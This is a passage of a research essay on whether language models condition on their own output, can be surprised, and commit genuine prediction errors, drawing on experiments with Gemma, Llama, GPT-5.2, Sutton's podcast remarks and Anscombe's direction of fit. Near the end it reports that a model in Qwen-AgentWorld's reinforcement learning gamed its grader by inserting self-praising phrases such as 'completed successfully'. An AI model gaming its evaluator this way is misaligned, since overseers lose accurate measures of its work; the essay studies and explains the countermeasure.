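In at least one experiment, a model treated its own output as evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it answer again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and in some conditions added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the answer raised the probability Gemma gave to that option by 0.21 on average. The answer was a single letter, sampled from a prediction that Gemma could have made again from the question, so it should have counted as almost no additional evidence.

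The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is nearly the reverse of what Ortega and colleagues recommend, since another model might know something that Gemma didn't. It also suggests that confounding isn't the whole explanation, because a model that mistook its own answer for a knowledgeable writer's should have been influenced by the other model's answer as well. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency.

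Gemma relied much less on a visible answer when the answer was easy to check. In a task where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma switched away from it 74.5% of the time.

Language models playing slot-machine games sometimes repeat past choices, as conditioning predicts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories of a game with ten buttons, in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, tending instead to choose the button that had paid best so far. Reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning and choices cut the rate of choosing the most frequent button from 70% to 35% in histories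 with up to ten repetitions, but the bias remained strong in histories with many repetitions.

These histories came from a program that pressed buttons at random, so the result concerns how the models read supplied choices. Simple copying would explain it equally well. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024), an agent made its own choices between two options with the same average reward and nearly always settled on one after a few steps. Either conditioning on its own choices or overreacting to a few lucky rewards would produce this.

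The hidden cause can also be the writer's ability. Douglas and colleagues point out that a model trained on many different players learns to treat each move as evidence about who is playing. Since a player who has made several mistakes is likely to make more, this inference could explain part of the self-conditioning described in the previous section.

Similar problems occur in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 continue 150 chats between people and ChatGPT. Another model judged that 14% of GPT-5.2's 729 replies were distorted by something in the assistant's earlier turns, such as an invented fact about a novel, which later replies treated as true. The researchers then replaced the assistant's turns with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the replies judged distorted. The judge found none of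 the original problems in the new replies.

Length alone therefore doesn't explain the distortion. But the replacement also removed the false statements, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have relied on them less in a user's message. Older models also wrote most of the earlier turns, so those turns were supplied text rather than GPT-5.2's own output.

Some developers now delete the assistant's earlier turns so that the model can't use its own answers as evidence. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls this *assistant omission*. Unlike treating those answers as interventions, omission also removes the context needed to interpret the user's replies. For example, a user who writes "make the second paragraph shorter" is referring to text that the model can no longer see. Huang and colleagues found that omission made replies slightly worse in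 ordinary chats, although it recovered some of the accuracy that models lose when a maths problem arrives in pieces. *Agentic Context Management* instead uses a second model to decide when to delete the turns, but that model also tended to accept the assistant's earlier reasoning whenever it could see it.

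## Does a genuine error need a target the system did not produce?

A mismatch between a prediction and a self-generated token can change what a network does next, but at a sampling temperature of 1, it can't show that the prediction was wrong about anything. Whether to call the mismatch an error is partly a question of definition. The people who disagree about the definition also disagree about facts, such as whether a language model predicts anything apart from its own next token, and whether anything in the model changes when a prediction fails.

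### Can a language model be surprised?

In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that language models must have learned how the world works in order to imitate so much text. Sutton replied that they have learned only what people would say. He argued that a system that models the world can check its predictions against what actually happens, which serves as a "ground truth". A language model in a conversation doesn't predict how the other person will respond, so on this view nothing the person says can prove it wrong.

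Patel pointed out that anyone can ask a model what the user will say next and get an answer. Sutton accepted this but denied that the answer was a substantive prediction, because the model wouldn't be surprised if something else happened and wouldn't change as a result. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction does exactly that, since the model predicts what comes next and then updates on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is "what they should say", not what the world returns.

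Sutton's description fits a model that is writing. *From Tokens to States* (2026) formalizes the same idea. The state of the world is the text so far, the model's action is the next token, and the world responds by adding that token to the text. Because this response contains only what the model produced, it can't show that the model was wrong.

The description doesn't fit a model that is reading, because the network also makes a prediction at every position in a user's message, where the next token comes from the world. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured these predictions in five instruct models during simulated conversations, with a small Qwen model playing the user. Entropy was clearly higher in the user's turns than in the assistant's, so the models predicted the user's words less confidently. Sutton seems to have had reading in mind a minute later, when he argued that next-token prediction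 isn't a goal because tokens "come at you" and predicting them doesn't influence them. Tokens that come from outside a model can also prove its predictions wrong.

As evidence that models adjust within a context, Patel said that a model working on a maths problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again. This is weak evidence of surprise, since the model could be using its knowledge of maths without referring to what it had predicted. The sentence-pair experiments described earlier are better evidence, at least for the largest model and sentences with pronouns.

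Sutton's stronger argument is about learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the host mentioned that assistants remember facts about their users and do some in-context learning. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Javed, who has founded a company with Sutton, said that more context does change a model's state, and that the model learned in training how to predict from a changed state, but that it learns nothing further while people use it. He contrasted this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

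All of this is true of a model with fixed weights, but it doesn't rule out an error comparison. The coin predictor from an earlier section is also a fixed program, and it corrects its forecast by a fraction of each error. It loses those corrections when someone clears its counts, just as a language model loses what it has picked up when the conversation ends. A person who can't form new memories has a similar limitation and can still be surprised by a loud noise. Sutton is right by definition if surprise has to leave a lasting change, but if it only has to alter what the system does next, the surprise states in Llama-3.1-70B are evidence against Sutton's claim.

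### Prediction error in the brain and in training

According to predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the mismatches to correct itself. Active inference extends the theory to action. An animal can reduce a mismatch by changing its expectations or by changing the world so that the expected input arrives.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models fit this account except that their loop from action to perception is weak. A model's words affect the world, since people follow its plans and publish its text, but these effects usually reach only a later version of the model, through its training data, perhaps a year afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues also compare a deployed model, whose output is added to its input without being marked as its own, to a person with delusion of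 control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences.

The weak loop was a reasonable description of most uses of language models in 2023. Today, an agent that runs a command reads the result before it writes its next word, so the loop can close within seconds. Kulveit and colleagues count in-context learning and live web search as a minimal version of the loop, but say that feedback from deployment into training is still missing. Some systems now have that feedback. Javed gives the example of the coding tool Cursor, whose developers update the weights of its autocomplete model using data from many users at once.

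Pezzulo and colleagues, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, raise a deeper objection. They argue that living things build their models of the world by acting in it for a purpose, which gives their predictions a meaning and importance that a model trained on text can't have. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear as the loop between action and observation gets tighter. That is a forecast, and a tighter loop wouldn't by itself make the outcome matter to the model. But the objection is about whether a model understands or cares about its predictions, and a prediction can be wrong even if the model does neither.

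The forum post *Predictive Processing* (2026) places prediction error entirely in training. Its author takes the theory to mean that prediction error updates the brain's connections and that conscious experience follows from this. The author reasons that if language models were conscious today, they would be conscious only during training. A database of memories wouldn't help, because it changes the context but not the model's ability to predict. A footnote adds that the base model doesn't learn or update from prompts. The author offers this as an implication of one theory and thinks researchers can't yet test whether a model has the right internal states.

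During training, the training program compares predictions with targets outside the network, and the network itself does exactly what it would do with the same text and weights after training. So if error has to occur inside the network, a training pass contains no more of it than ordinary reading does, which is awkward for the training-only view. A defender could answer that the network and the training program form one system, and that only a change in the weights corrects the model of the world stored in them.

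This answer is consistent, but it leaves out part of what predictive processing describes. *Perception versus action* (Shea, 2013) explains that in perception the brain continually adjusts its expectations to match the current input. Someone who mistakes a coat on a door for a person corrects the mistake at a second glance, usually without learning anything lasting. That correction is more like the changing activations of a network with fixed weights than like a weight update.

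### Shopping lists

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a case that helps to separate two ways a prediction and an outcome can disagree (quoted in Frost 2012, *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains by what gets altered when the two don't match. In the detective's case, that is the list.

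The shopping list and the detective's list could contain exactly the same words, and a language model's four probabilities after "So long and thanks for" can likewise serve as either kind of list. When the model reads supplied text, they work like the detective's list, except that the model produces them in advance. If the author's next word is "that", any error is in the prediction. When the model writes, the sampler uses the probabilities as a shopping list, and the token is supposed to conform to them.

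A transformer's output probabilities do not show whether they are being used to predict supplied text or to choose the next token. Sentences can be ambiguous in a similar way. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, discusses the example "I am going to fail this exam". This is a prediction based on evidence if the speaker has failed every other exam in the class, but it expresses an intention if the speaker wants to annoy their parents. The two uses differ in how the speaker would justify the statement.

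Pretraining treats a language model's probabilities as forecasts of what authors wrote, while the rewards in reinforcement learning are more like reasons for acting. Sutton's remark that the next token is what the model should say therefore suits the later stages of training better than pretraining.

Shea suggests a further way to tell the two jobs apart. In predictive coding, a computational version of the theory, the same kind of calculation can reduce prediction error in both perception and action. In perception the expectation changes to match the input, whereas in action it stays fixed and the body moves until the input matches it. An animal with low blood sugar has to eat, because expecting low blood sugar wouldn't solve the problem. Shea leaves open what determines whether the brain adjusts an expectation or holds it fixed.

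Earlier experiments include examples of both directions of fit in language models. Claude usually called the prefilled word "bread" an accident, treating the word as the error. Qwen3-8B continued from Serval's altered record number, adjusting its expectations to fit the text. The difference may come from the prompt, since Lindsey asked about the word and Serval let the model continue. If so, the direction of fit isn't a fixed property of a network's predictions, and the same model might keep or abandon its intention depending on the context.

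Frost thinks the idea of direction of fit is "hopeless", because beliefs and intentions aren't mirror images. A belief is always true or false, but an intention may have no corresponding action to assess. Anscombe's example is a man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, so he never begins to buy any. It also makes little sense to demand that the world fit our wishes. If last year's jeans are too tight, insisting that they ought to fit would be petulant, because jeans can't recognise the demand or act on it.

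Frost recasts Anscombe's distinction as one between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance. Someone who means to press Button A but clumsily presses Button B has made a mistake in performance, even if they had no false belief about where the buttons were.

An unlikely sample is not a clear case of either mistake. The sampler, like the jeans, can't recognise a demand or respond to one. The network gave "that" a probability of .08, and the sampler followed the probabilities. But if the network and the sampler together count as the speaker, a slip is conceivable. Suppose the network has planned an answer about butter and gives "butter" a probability of .999, but the sampler draws "margarine". That looks a lot like pressing Button B. Whether it is a slip depends on the plan as well as the probability, because an unlikely word that fits the plan equally well wouldn't be one.

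### Can a sample violate the distribution it came from?

A single token can contradict a probabilistic prediction only if the prediction gave it zero probability, and the softmax gives every token a positive probability. This applies to both supplied and sampled tokens. If the predicted probabilities of A, B and C are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a single C is unlikely but doesn't refute the prediction.

A long series can come much closer. Suppose the network makes this prediction 100 times, independently. C should follow about 10 times, with a standard deviation of 3. If C follows 60 times, chance is not a believable explanation. In supplied text, the natural conclusion is that the prediction was wrong and should have given C a probability nearer 0.6. If the tokens were supposed to be samples at a temperature of 1, the prediction itself sets the correct frequency, so the engineer should look for a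 bug in the sampler. As in Anscombe's story, the same mismatch can be evidence against the prediction or against the program that carried it out, depending on whether the tokens were supposed to follow the prediction.

A temperature of 0 complicates this, because the sampler now picks "all" every time, although the network gives it a probability of only .44. The prediction is acceptable as an instruction to the sampler, since the operator chose a rule that always takes the top word. But it is badly wrong as a forecast of the network's own next word, and wrong in the same direction every time. So a model's own text can reveal a systematic error in its predictions, but this error concerns the sampling setting and gives the model no information about the subject of the text.

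### Five conditions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several conditions as one. They are easier to assess separately, taking "the system" to be the network with its weights fixed:

1. The system holds a prediction before the outcome arrives.
2. The prediction leaves the outcome open.
3. Some state in the system varies with the mismatch.
4. The system uses that state in later processing.
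5. The outcome depends on something outside the system that the prediction could get right or wrong.

Sutton's position seems to require all five, and also to require that using the mismatch include changing the weights. The training-only view also requires a weight change. The functional view, which defines an error by what it does inside a system, requires only a prediction, a state that tracks the mismatch, and some use of that state.

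| Case | Prediction held | Outcome left open | Mismatch tracked | Mismatch used | Outside target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Llama-3.1-70B | Yes, in Llama-3.1-70B | Yes |
| Own samples, temperature 1 | Yes | Yes, though the prediction sets the odds | Yes, in Llama-3.1-70B | Yes, in Llama-3.1-70B | No |
| Own text, temperature 0 | Yes | No, given the sampling rule | As at temperature 1 | As at temperature 1 | Only the temperature setting |
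| Prefilled response | Yes | Yes | Probably, as in other supplied text | Sometimes, in a check against a cached intention | Yes, but perhaps only an experimenter's random choice |
| User replies and tool results | Yes | Yes | Probably, but untested | Probably, but untested | Yes |

The two columns on the mismatch use a loose standard that doesn't require a stored prediction, so the surprise states may come from a fresh estimate instead. An advocate of the functional view who requires a stored prediction can't yet answer yes in any row.

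The entry for prefilled responses is also too simple, because a network may represent surprise differently when the text in its turn isn't what it would have written. To test whether the chat format had rotated Llama's surprise states, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the format fixed and gave the instruct model conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or a small Qwen model's. The directions were still nearly as far apart as before, so the format is unlikely to be the main cause. But the model can respond to the difference in source only through the words, and Qwen's words may have differed in quality as well as style.

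The only clear difference between supplied text and samples at a temperature of 1 is that supplied text provides an outside target. The identity argument may seem to count against the view that a genuine error requires such a target, since it sounds arbitrary to say that a network detects an error in one case but not in the other when its states are the same in both.

But whether something is an error often depends on facts outside the system. A stopped clock, for example, is right at one hour and wrong at the next, though its hands haven't moved. The identity argument concerns only the network's states, so it is still defensible to hold that an error requires an outside target. The drawback of this view is that a network's activations alone could not settle whether an error had occurred, because the experimenter would also have to know where the token came from.

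The functional view has the opposite problem, since it seems to count too much as error. When the sampler draws an unlikely word, nothing has gone wrong in the world, and the network's surprise state is responding to a random number. Similarly, a smoke alarm triggered by dice rolls would not be detecting a fire when it went off.

An advocate can reply that the dice are the wrong comparison, because training on documents shaped these networks, and in documents a surprising word usually means something, such as a change of topic. A response learned this way can still be a surprise signal when the network's own output triggers it, just as a smoke alarm is still a smoke alarm when steam sets it off. The response may even be appropriate, since the text after an unlikely word really is less familiar, whoever chose the word, and the next prediction should often be less confident. This reply supports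 calling the response surprise more than it supports calling it error, because a less confident next prediction doesn't imply that the last one was mistaken.

A target the system did not produce seems necessary for error in one ordinary sense, in which a system gets something wrong and could have done better. But a network can register a mismatch and respond to it without such a target. A model that treats its own sample as an intervention can respond to the mismatch without treating its prediction as wrong.

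### What the world returns between a model's turns

Deployed agents satisfy Sutton's demand for a ground truth more often than the interview suggests. An agent writes a command, a terminal runs it, and the output enters the context before the agent writes again. That output depends on what the agent did, but the agent's prediction doesn't determine it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes such a record as a single sequence of tokens, with a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. One next-token predictor uses the sequence so far to predict an action after each observation and an observation after each action.

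Sutton claims that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, tests something very close to this. The researchers recorded agents working in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. They gave a model the history up to some action and asked it to write what the environment would return. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the model has to predict that the script will run out of memory. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded 2,170 such predictions against the real output.

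General models with no special training for the task did fairly well. GPT-5.4 scored 58.25 out of 100, against 58.71 for the team's largest specially trained model. Training on more than 10 million recorded interactions raised the scores of two Qwen models from 54.74 to 58.71 and from 47.73 to 56.39. These scores are quality ratings, not percentages of correct predictions, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities rated. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models have no predictions about what will happen.

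Models can also make predictions about people. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict what follows their actions, and one of its test environments includes simulated users. In the paper's examples, the trained model considers several plausible user replies before it predicts one. Sutton said language models lack this kind of prediction.

Sutton could answer that a model that predicts the world when asked may not do so while it acts. In both experiments, the model writes its prediction as text, whereas a working agent usually goes straight to its next action. The agent's network assigns probabilities to the tokens of a tool's output, but the software discards them. Those predictions may also be poor. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that the later stages of training typically adjust only the assistant's own outputs, so a chat model's expectations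 about tool results may come mostly from pretraining.

Some developers now make prediction part of the task. In *WMLLM* (2026), an agent has to predict the consequences of a proposed solution before it acts, and the prediction error contributes to its training. During training, this meets most of Sutton's conditions, including the change to the weights. After training, the agent can still compare its written prediction with the result, since both are text in its context, and a user could read the comparison too. The agent generates the written prediction, but the target is outside the agent, unlike the target of a prediction about the next self-generated token.

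*Qwen-AgentWorld* also shows that a model can exploit a target that is only loosely tied to the world. During reinforcement learning, another model graded the predicted outputs. The model being trained learned to insert phrases praising its own work, for example that an operation had "completed successfully", which raised its grades without making its predictions more accurate. The researchers countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programs that checked whether a prediction was correct. If a system can influence how its error is measured, it can reduce the measured error without predicting better, so an outside target helps only if the system can't influence it in this way.

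Not every mismatch with an outside target deserves correction. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) points out that when an agent learns to predict whatever its environment returns, the target depends on what the environment happens to reveal, which may have little to do with what the agent should do next. For example, a terminal's output often includes the number the computer assigned to a running program. If the agent predicts 42731 and the terminal prints 18204, the surprise is large and the target comes entirely from outside the model, but the scoring rules of *Qwen-AgentWorld* accept either number.
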